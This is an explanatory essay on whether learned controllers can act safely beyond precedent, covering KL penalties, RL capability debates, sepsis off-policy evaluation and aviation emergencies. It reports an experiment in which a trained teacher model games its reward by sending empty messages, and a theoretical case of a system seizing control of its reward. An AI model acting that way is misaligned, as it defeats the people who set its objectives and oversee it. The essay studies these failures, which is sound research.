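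More data would normally shrink such errors, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it hardly helps after a simple event that has never happened before. Their imitator is an idealized Bayesian one. It considers every computer program that might predict people's actions, starts by giving shorter programs more weight (each extra bit halves the weight), and then shifts weight toward the programs whose predictions come true. The proof goes roughly as follows:

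1. Take any program that predicts people well. Some longer program makes the same predictions until an event E occurs, and from then on predicts that people will do whatever earns a high reward.
2. The extra instructions take some number of bits, Δ. They have to describe the event, the reward, a target level of reward and a search for actions that reach it. The longer program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
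3. As long as E has never occurred, the two programs have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data has changed the ratio of their weights.
4. When E occurs, a share of at least about 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's weight therefore predicts reward-seeking. A system that now starts seeking reward pays at most about Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

The total penalty stays bounded because the imitator also learns from what the system does. After a few reward-seeking actions, it gives such actions a higher probability, so each further one adds almost nothing to the total. If Δ were 1,000 bits and the system took a million actions, the average penalty would be 0.001 bits per action.

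A longer record contains more of the simplest events, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that rises without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

If the new leak produced a sensor reading that nobody had ever seen, that would be a simple unprecedented event. The imitator could not rule out that operators would respond by flooding the plant, so the penalty might no longer stop the system from flooding it. That would prevent a false rejection. But the imitator could not rule out that operators would vent toxic gas either. The system's choice between the two would depend on the reward, and venting might score higher if the reward measured only the state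 of the plant.

Cohen and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which a very capable system gets the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem shows that a policy with high reward and low penalty exists, but a weak system might never find it.

They don't conclude that another measure of distance would do better. One alternative, *total variation distance*, measures how much probability the system has moved from some actions to others. If this distance is limited, only the actions with the highest reward become more likely, even if the model of human behavior is perfect. This is true whether people took those actions one time in ten or never.

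### A teacher who stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive.

They first tried a penalty with a fixed weight. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence for each 256-token conversation.

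With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, giving half the maximum reward every time. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing to send them used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

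Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89 percent of pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85 percent.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that the teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the real conversations in the training data. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though the average penalty per token was lower. Developers who watch only the penalty per token could therefore miss the shift toward empty replies.

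The experiment supports part of the theory. A system received a penalty when it switched to a simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, then almost no further penalty for continuing it. However, the experiment did not include an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. The researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

### An imitator that asks for help

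Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda introduced in 2022. It keeps a set of the most credible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Imagine that two models of the operators are still credible when the new leak begins.

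| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Flood | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Vent gas | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | 0.6 |

If the correct model is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real demonstrator would. A system within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, and it never does anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues sum up the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". If the set is large enough, the correct model stays in it forever with high probability.

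This closes the gap that the theorem exposed, but it also brings back false rejections. If even one credible model gives flooding a probability of zero, the system can't flood, even when the operators would have. If the models disagree completely, every action gets a probability of zero and the system can only ask for help. That is better than silently throttling, provided someone can answer in time. The probability of asking does fall toward zero, since the sum of its cubes over an infinite future is finite. But that result doesn't establish when the last request will come, and credible models are likely to disagree in a new kind of emergency.

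No one has yet built a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set with several separately trained networks, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all leave out the same possibility. They also accept that the method limits how far a system can surpass people.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Even without a penalty, a language model may stay within what its base model could already do. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, so it can't reward an answer the model never produces. If a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using the right approach, that approach will appear in only about one in 625 such sets of attempts.

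Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using tasks with answers that a program can check. They usually measure *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their base models with one attempt but fewer with many. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Training had made the model more reliable on some problems it could already solve but left it unable to solve others within those attempts.

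Yue and colleagues left the KL penalty out of their own training runs, so it did not cause the drop in the success rate over 128 attempts. When they added a small penalty, that rate fell much further, while the success rate on a single attempt stayed about the same.

Wu and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts per problem and got a similar result. One trained model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Training still made models much more reliable on some tasks. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, it raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent, though the base and trained models both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

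*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counterexample. Sun and colleagues wrote a family of programming puzzles in an invented language, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A base model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and switched to rewarding only complete solutions once a few began to appear. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly until the model solved the whole family.

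The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts, but its average success rate could still have been as high as 1 in 4,300. For a safety envelope, that is little better than zero, because an action that a system takes once in 4,300 tries is no use in an emergency. The partial credit was decisive because it gave the model a way to improve before it had ever succeeded. A plant could offer similar partial credit if the pressure started to fall soon after a correct first step, but not if flooding helped only once it was complete.

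Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, varied which methods a small model was taught before reinforcement learning. One version learned to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, one by working backward, and one by choosing between the two at random. All three got about 80 percent of the short puzzles right. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, the version taught both methods reached at least 95 percent, because it learned which method suited which puzzle. The versions taught one method leveled off at about 60 and 50 percent. Neither learned the other method, although using it would have earned more reward.

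Multi-step tasks leave more room for new combinations. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used a KL penalty while training a model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the trained model solved five that the base model had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model had solved. On pure mathematics, which was not part of the training, it gained three and lost three. They conclude that training can extend what such agents can do, but a five-to-one split is weak evidence, since six coin tosses come out at least that uneven about 22 percent of the time.

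Later results have not settled the matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer competition problems and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent by itself.

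A few unusual choices can therefore change everything that follows, as the silent teacher's first replies did. This weakens the case for judging novelty one action at a time, because a long answer can take 96 percent of its tokens from the base model and still reach a result that model seldom reaches.

The two camps partly mean different things by "could already produce". The base model can already do a great deal if one success in thousands of attempts counts, but training plainly adds some abilities if they have to be usable. Most of these experiments used small models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about much larger models that are trained for longer. They suggest that the range of behavior in the starting model matters, and that a model is much more likely to learn a useful action if training rewards steps toward it.

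### Whether developers still use the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty toward a base model. Practice has since become more varied. *DeepSeek-V3.2* kept the penalty in its training formula but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports no KL penalty for any of its specialist models.

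Dropping the penalty removes the only term that ties the training objective to human behavior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with a weight of zero, the objective makes no reference to the base model. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) suggest in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that models usually stay close to the base model anyway, because training starts there and developers rarely continue until the model stops changing. If developers trained for longer, models might not stay as close.

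Other developers keep a penalty but change the reference point it measures from. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the version of the model that collected the latest data. The developers of one model that Wu and colleagues tested reset the reference point periodically during training. Such a penalty limits the size of each change but not the total distance from human behavior.

The distance can grow quickly if training takes each best policy as the new reference and starts again. By the formula for the best policy, two rounds at weight β have the same effect as one round at β/2. In the plant, with the true values and a weight of 0.2, the probability of flooding is 5 percent after the first round, 74 percent after the second and 99 percent after the third. The probability of a harmful action would rise just as fast if the reward overrated it by as much, but an action that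 started with zero probability would stay at zero.

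## Why clinical records cannot vouch for untried treatments

Even if a learner can propose a new treatment, someone still has to decide whether to use it. In medicine, the first evidence usually comes from records of past patients, because doctors can't ethically try an unproven treatment just to see what happens. If the records contain too few cases of the proposed treatment, they can't support it, however good it is.

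Research on sepsis, an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, shows how this happens. Treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Researchers usually sort the dose of each into five levels, which gives 25 combinations, and have a policy choose one every four hours. Many of them use MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital.

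### Reweighting past cases

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do, using cases treated under an old one. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to past cases in which the new policy was likely to make the same choices. If π is the new policy and π_β the behavior policy, the weight of a case is

*w* = product over all steps of π(a|s) / π_β(a|s),

and the estimated value is the average of *w* times the outcome. A steadier but slightly biased version, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases.

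Both versions need *overlap*, meaning that the behavior policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. In the plant, a policy of always flooding has one matching case, with a weight of 1,000, and the other 999 cases have a weight of zero. The policy's estimated value is 0.6, the outcome of the matching case. If the log contained no flooding, every weight would be zero. The basic method would return 0, and the weighted version would have to divide zero by zero. Neither result would depend on whether flooding saves or destroys the plant.

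The longer the treatment, the fewer patient records match a policy from start to finish. If a policy agreed with the doctors half the time at each of 13 steps, it would match a patient's whole treatment in only about one case in 8,000. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that on average only 25 had a weight above zero, meaning that they counted toward the estimate. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

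### When the sickest patients drop out

A lack of overlap doesn't always count against a new policy. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 are mildly ill and 100 are severely ill. Doctors treat half of the mild cases and all of the severe ones. Ninety-eight percent of the mild cases survive with or without treatment, and half of the severe cases survive, so overall survival is 93.2 percent.

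A policy of never treating anyone matches only the 450 untreated mild cases, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival rate at 98 percent, higher than the doctors achieved. If every severe patient would die without treatment, the true rate is 88.2 percent. The basic method also gives 88.2 percent, but only because it counts the unmatched severe patients as zeros, which here means deaths. It would give the same figure even if all of them would have recovered without treatment.

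Gottesman and colleagues saw this effect in real data. When they scored policies with one weighted method, never giving fluids or vasopressors seemed to beat every other policy they compared, including the doctors' own. Their learning algorithm made a similar mistake. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because the record contained many deaths with aggressive treatment and no data on what happened without it. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) leaves out statistical off-policy evaluation, partly because a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients would score misleadingly well.

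### The AI Clinician and its critics

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known learned sepsis policy, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units. The program sorted patients into 750 states using 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. It gained 100 points when a patient survived and lost 100 when a patient died. To make the policy safer, they left out transitions seen fewer than five times, so the policy could choose only among treatments that doctors had given reasonably often.

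The researchers built 500 versions of the model and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its estimated value. In the second database, that value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The model recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and it would have given vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the model's recommendations.

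The size of the gain is a reason to doubt it. Rewards were discounted by 1 percent per step, and stays in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps. A value of 56.9 therefore corresponds roughly to a death rate of 17 percent, close to the 16.4 percent of patients who actually died in the hospital. By the same conversion, a value of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 2 percent died.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs also appeared to do better than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They attributed this to how the cases were weighted. When the AI Clinician departs from what the doctors did, the case gets almost no weight, so the difficult cases hardly affect its score, while the doctors' estimate includes all of their deaths.

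They also objected to the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step, so the record shows a vasopressor given at normal pressure. In their partial reproduction, the policy recommended no treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. They agreed that the no-drug estimate covers only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias can't explain the AI Clinician's score, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This answers the specific charge but doesn't show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the policy were typical. Komorowski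 and colleagues also accepted that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, whichever was right.

The researchers also defended restricting the system to familiar treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 percent of the doctors' choices matched the recommended treatment. The policy as a whole could still be new, because it could routinely recommend a treatment that doctors seldom chose. The researchers said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing.

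### Rare treatments and unusual patients

Clinicians have good reason to distrust rare choices in a record, because doctors often make them for unusual patients. Suppose a database records 1,000 patients as being in the same state. 980 get the usual treatment, and 80 percent of them survive. The other 20 get a rare treatment, and half of them survive. The rare treatment looks much worse, but it helped the patients who got it if doctors gave it only to those with a complication missing from the database, and only 30 percent of them would have survived on the usual treatment.

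This is *confounding*, in which something outside the recorded state affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Confounding can also make a bad treatment look good if doctors reserve that treatment for patients who seem stronger than their measurements suggest. A longer record doesn't remove the bias, and neither does importance sampling, which compares patients only by their recorded states.

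For example, doctors may take a dying patient off vasopressors when they judge further care futile. Komorowski and colleagues removed such patients from their data because the doctors were no longer choosing treatments to maximize survival. Komorowski's team suspected something similar in the example from Jeter and colleagues, where doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose.

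Which patients count as alike also depends on how the program sorts them. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26 percent of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14 percent.

They therefore advise researchers to consider only treatments with enough data, since "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried", and hope to find the best of the decisions doctors already make. Three of the AI Clinician's developers helped write this advice. It seems right for learning from records alone. But it is a rule about what the data can support, and an envelope that enforced it at the bedside would also block a rare treatment that a doctor had good reason to choose.

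### How much the record leaves open

In ICU-Sepsis, a widely used test simulator built from MIMIC-III, almost half of the patients would receive a treatment too rare to evaluate, even under the doctors' own policy. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) examined how the simulator handles gaps in the data. Only 2,238 of its 17,825 pairs of a patient state and a treatment appear in the record more than 20 times, so it uses assumed results for the rest. By default, a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones in that state. Another setting makes every rare treatment fatal.

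The table shows estimated survival under both settings, along with the highest figure that the data allow.

| Policy | Patients given a rare treatment | Survival if rare treatments are fatal | Survival if they are average | Highest possible survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only common treatments | 0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 4% | 76.2% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
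| Doctors | 48% | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random choice | 99% | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

The data can't rule out that the doctors' policy, including its rare choices, is better than the best policy built from common treatments, or that choosing at random is better still, although the latter is medically absurd. Among comparisons in which rare treatments matter, Alif and colleagues could settle only 6.6 percent without further assumptions. The share rose to 46.3 percent when they assumed that the losing policy's rare treatments were no better than the average of the common ones, but that assumption excludes the case of a rare treatment that works unusually well.

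Neither setting can show the harm of refusing such a treatment. Avoiding rare treatments is always right if they are fatal, and some common treatment is always at least as good if they are average. A policy restricted to common treatments can therefore get the best possible score on the benchmark, whatever the rare ones would do for real patients. Alif and colleagues warn that giving a treatment rarely "does not make it unsafe".

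### Learning from deaths

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for treatments to avoid, and they judge them by deaths instead of rarity. They define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever the doctors do next. Their program receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The resulting value, Q_D(s,a), is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment *a*, assuming the best possible care from then on. The policy must then satisfy

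π(a|s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a).

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 percent of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

This rule has no term for how often doctors gave the treatment. In a table whose entries start at zero, an untried treatment would keep a Q_D of zero, and the rule would not restrict it. In the plant example, suppose the outcome scores are the probabilities of saving the plant, and someone has worked out their true values for the new leak. The rule then limits throttling to 10 percent of the time and holding to 20 percent, so the controller must flood at least 70 percent of the time. Given the same information, BCQ and conservative Q-learning would still throttle.

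But the rule would permit venting toxic gas just as freely if nobody had tried it. Without the corrected values, it would limit throttling only to 80 percent, the figure from the old leaks. Q_D also assumes the best later care, so one untried treatment with an untested value of zero is enough to make a dead end look survivable.

The working system may still judge untried treatments, because its neural networks estimate their values from those of similar treatments. To reduce the effect of extreme guesses, Fatemi and colleagues judge a state by the median value of its 25 treatments instead of the highest. They acknowledge that the networks probably still extrapolate beyond the data.

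Fatemi and colleagues used records of 19,611 patients and kept a fifth for testing. Among patients who died, the system flagged as harmful more than 12 percent of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 percent. Confounding remains a problem, because doctors may give certain treatments mainly to people who are already dying. The researchers compared 77 survivors with 74 patients who died and found the groups very similar before the first warning. This is reassuring about the measurements in the database, but the groups could still have differed in ways it did not record.

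### From records to trials

Most recent sepsis research still stays close to recorded practice. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) requires the program to assign no value to actions absent from the data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used conservative Q-learning to choose steroid doses and tested the result on past records.

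Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to propose treatments as doctors would, then had a second program choose the one it rated most valuable. They limited the choice to these proposals because maximizing value alone favors "precisely the treatments the records cannot verify". The policy scored higher than the doctors on MIMIC-III patients held out from training, but that score is also an estimate from old cases.

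The largest recent result concerns a simpler choice, when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for septic shock patients already receiving norepinephrine. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a rule for this choice on 3,608 patients and tested it on records from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended starting vasopressin in 87 percent of the patients in those records, whereas doctors started it in 31 percent. When the doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the odds of death were 19 percent lower, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients.

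Overlap is much less of a problem here because there are only two options and doctors had chosen each thousands of times. Confounding is still possible, though Kalimouttou and colleagues ran several checks for it. A critical care physician said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

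A randomized trial solves both problems by assigning treatments independently of the doctors' habits and of anything they notice about the patient. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial comparing starting vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) with starting it at a high one (0.4). The trial will test whether earlier vasopressin saves lives, but it will not test the learned rule.

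Another trial is relevant to the AI Clinician's general advice because it compared early vasopressors and less fluid with a fluids-first approach. According to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian study finds no survival benefit from earlier vasopressors*, survival after 90 days was similar, though fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group developed fluid in the lungs (0.6 percent versus 5.0 percent). The trial didn't test doses tailored to each patient, so the AI Clinician could still be right about individuals. But the trial's result doesn't support a fall in deaths as large as the one estimated from the records.

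Trials need many similar patients, which a first-of-its-kind emergency doesn't provide. Expert judgment is one alternative. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) graded physicians' choices on test cases using experts' ratings of the possible treatments. Experts can rate a treatment that no such patient has ever received, although they can be wrong.

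## Emergencies in which the right response had little or no precedent

Unlike treatment records, accident investigations describe, sometimes second by second, what people did once their training no longer fit the situation, and what happened next. In a few famous cases, someone did something that worked but that a learned envelope would probably have blocked. In others, people made matters worse by doing what they had always done.

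### Flying without control surfaces

On July 19, 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 was cruising at 37,000 feet over Iowa when a fan disk in its tail engine broke apart. The airplane, a DC-10, used hydraulic pressure to move every control surface on its wings and tail. It had three separate hydraulic systems in case one failed, but the breakup disabled all three. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), the official US investigation, the control surfaces stopped moving about a minute after the engine failed.

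The airplane began to roll to the right. Its captain, Al Haynes, closed the left engine's throttle and fully opened the right engine's, and the wings slowly leveled. The crew steered with those two engines for more than 40 minutes. They reached the airport at Sioux City but touched down at about 215 knots instead of 140, descending more than five times as fast as in a normal landing. The right wing hit first, and the airplane broke up and caught fire. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

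The manufacturer, the airline and the regulator had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need a procedure. Crews practiced losing at most two of the three systems, after which the third still moves the control surfaces. United's maintenance experts couldn't help either. As Haynes recalled in *The Crash of United Flight 232* (1991), a talk he gave at NASA, the experts had the airplane's whole history on their computers, but they suggested only things the crew had already tried or couldn't do without hydraulics. It also took the crew some time to convince them that all three systems had failed.

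The pilots also had to act against habit. An airplane with fixed control surfaces rises and falls in a slow cycle, the phugoid, which lasts about a minute in a large jet. The nose drops, the speed builds until the wings produce more lift, the nose rises, and the speed falls again. To stop the cycle, the pilots had to add power as the nose dropped and the airplane sped up, then close the throttles as the nose rose and the airplane slowed toward a stall. Haynes described both moves as the opposite of what a pilot would normally do. The airplane could take 20 to 40 seconds to respond fully, so the crew had to make each correction that far ahead.

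A limit learned from ordinary flights would probably have blocked these moves. Pilots in cruise keep the wing engines at nearly equal thrust, so a model of their behavior would give a full split in thrust almost no probability. BCQ would drop the action, and a filter that rejects improbable actions would substitute a more usual one. SPIBB would copy pilots' normal response to a roll, turning the control column the other way, which no longer had any effect. UNISafe would hand control to its fallback, but a fallback designed for normal flight would also use the control surfaces.

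Inverse constraint learning might have done better. Pilots gain nothing by splitting the throttles in ordinary cruise, so their never doing it is only weak evidence that it is dangerous. A program with a sensible threshold could have left the action allowed.

Steering by thrust was the right choice even though it was unlikely to end in a safe landing. The NTSB had DC-10 pilots fly the damaged airplane in a simulator. They could control its speed, direction or rate of descent separately, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible. The investigators concluded that nobody could have landed the airplane successfully on a runway. But Haynes first had to choose between splitting the throttles and letting the airplane roll onto its back. Since letting it roll offered almost no chance of survival, even a small chance of success justified trying to steer. A safety envelope that allowed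 only actions likely to end in a safe landing would have blocked the action that saved 184 people.

### Earlier crews that used thrust

Haynes had leveled the wings of Flight 232 with thrust long before Denny Fitch, a DC-10 instructor aboard as a passenger, reached the cockpit 13 minutes after the engine failed. According to Haynes, the crew had already done everything Fitch suggested at first. The timing matters because many accounts give Fitch much of the credit, and he had studied the 1985 crash of a Japan Air Lines 747 that lost all its hydraulics and had practiced similar failures in a simulator. If he had brought the method to the cockpit, the crew would have been following a precedent.

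Fitch's main contribution was an extra pair of hands. Both pilots were holding their control columns, and the jammed lever of the tail engine sat between the two working throttles, so they couldn't move those throttles together. Fitch stood between the pilots and worked one throttle with each hand.

But the method had precedents. *Manual Manipulation of Engine Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (Burcham, Fullerton and Maine, 2004) lists accidents and incidents in which crews used thrust to control a damaged airplane or could have done so. The table shows five in which crews tried it.

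| Year | Airplane | Control surfaces still working | Use of thrust | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Turkish Airlines DC-10 | Ailerons and spoilers | More power to raise the nose | All 346 died |
| 1977 | Delta L-1011 | All except one jammed side of the tail | Less power under the wings, full power at the tail | All 52 survived |
| 1985 | Japan Air Lines 747 | Flaps | Unequal power on the two sides | 520 of 524 died |
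| 1989 | United DC-10 | None | Unequal power on the two sides | 112 of 296 died |
| 2003 | DHL A300 | None | Unequal power on the two sides | All 3 survived |

The Delta flight is the clearest precedent for controlling pitch with thrust. Shortly after takeoff from San Diego, the nose kept rising because a control surface on the left side of the tail had jammed. By 3,000 feet, the crew had tried every procedure for jammed controls, trim and hydraulics without success, and the airplane was slowing toward a stall. The captain, Jack McMahan, then closed the throttles of the two wing engines and kept the tail engine at full power.

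This worked because the wing engines hang below the airplane's center of gravity, so their thrust pushes the nose up, while the tail engine sits above it and pushes the nose down. But a pilot who is losing speed normally adds power. Steven Heidt, the flight engineer, says in Flight Safety Australia's *Midnight special* that he thought, "What in the world is he doing?"

Lockheed then revised the L-1011's manual, but United's crew flew a DC-10, which came from another manufacturer. McMahan's success would therefore have appeared in a record of L-1011 flights but not in one of DC-10 flights. The DC-10 record would have included the Turkish crash, in which the airplane had begun to level out when it hit the ground. It would also have included a 1972 American Airlines flight on which a cargo door failed near Windsor, Ontario, and damaged the controls. The crew used thrust to help control the airplane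 and landed safely in Detroit, but they still had limited use of the ailerons and elevators.

Steering by thrust after a total hydraulic failure had even less support. The NTSB reviewed earlier hydraulic failures in wide-body airliners and listed only one in which every system failed, the Japanese crash. In two others, in 1971 and 1981, the airplane lost three of its four systems and landed safely on the fourth. A program that scored responses by their outcomes would therefore have favored looking for a system that still worked, which Flight 232's crew did try by deploying a generator to power a backup pump. The program would have scored steering by thrust near zero, based on a single trial. That score would have been misleading, because the Japanese airplane, a 747, had also lost most of its vertical tail, which helps keep an airplane pointing straight.

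The novelty of Haynes's response, like that of any action, depends on how we describe it. Pilots of multi-engine airplanes learn early that unequal thrust turns an airplane, but hardly anyone had relied on thrust alone to control one, and nobody had landed a large airliner that way.

That had changed by the time of the Baghdad flight. On November 22, 2003, a missile hit the left wing of a DHL cargo plane just after it took off from the city. The wing caught fire and began to lose fuel, and all the hydraulics failed. The three crew members had no working control surfaces, as on Flight 232, but both engines still ran. In about ten minutes, they taught themselves to turn, climb and descend by adjusting the thrust. They let the landing gear drop under its own weight and returned to the airport. The plane landed fast and ran off the side of the runway, but all three survived.

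By then, pilots had had 14 years to learn from Sioux City. Haynes had lectured about it around the country, and the DC-10's manufacturer had sent advice to every airline that flew the type. A single well-explained accident can change what pilots are prepared to do, but adding Flight 232 to a record of millions of ordinary flights would have left the share of entries with split throttles close to zero. BCQ would therefore have ruled out the maneuver in Baghdad, as it would have in Iowa.

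### Evidence from deliberate tests

Engineers can learn more about an untried action by testing it than by waiting for accidents. In 1991, Burcham, Fullerton and Gilyard reported tests of throttle-only flight in simulations of four airplanes and in three real ones. Pilots had some control over every airplane, but landing in the simulators by moving the throttles by hand was extremely difficult. The researchers then had a computer translate the pilot's stick movements into throttle commands. Pilots using this system landed both of the simulated airplanes it was tried on.

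Later tests covered many more types of airplane. Burcham and colleagues report that pilots using only the throttles could usually keep an airplane in the air and hold its path to within a few degrees, but mostly couldn't land it safely. The computer-assisted system worked in all of its tests, including flights of an F-15 fighter and an MD-11 airliner, but as of 2004 no airplane carried it.

These tests also showed why copying the action from one airplane to another would be risky. On many airliners with engines below the wings, adding thrust raises the nose. On the F/A-18 fighter, the thrust acts slightly above the center of gravity, so adding it lowers the nose for the first three to five seconds. Some airplanes with high-mounted engines can take 10 to 20 seconds to start climbing. A program that had learned only from airliners might push a low-flying F/A-18 toward the ground. The position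 of the engines predicts the difference, even for a type of airplane that nobody has flown this way.

Engineers could use such results to expand an envelope so that it allows throttle-only flight whenever the control surfaces stop responding, even if no pilot in the flight log had ever used it. They would base this permission on physics and testing, and use the log only as evidence of what normal flight looks like.

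### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

On August 5, 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, where a local fire guard joined them. The fire crossed the gulch and cut off their route to the Missouri River, so they turned back and climbed through steep, dry grass as the fire gained on them. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, stopped and set fire to the grass in front of him. He then stepped into the burned patch, called to the others to join him and lay face down in the ashes.

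None of them did. The main fire passed around the burned patch, and Dodge survived almost unhurt. Two of the others reached safety through a gap in the rocks on the ridge, and the remaining 13 died.

Smokejumpers had learned to head for a ridge, where there is less to burn, or to turn and work through the fire to ground it had already burned. Firefighters also lit fires on purpose, but usually to remove fuel from the path of a fire still some way off. Dodge had no burned ground within reach, so he lit a fire to create some. His response followed from a principle his crew already knew, but lighting a fire looked like madness to men running from one.

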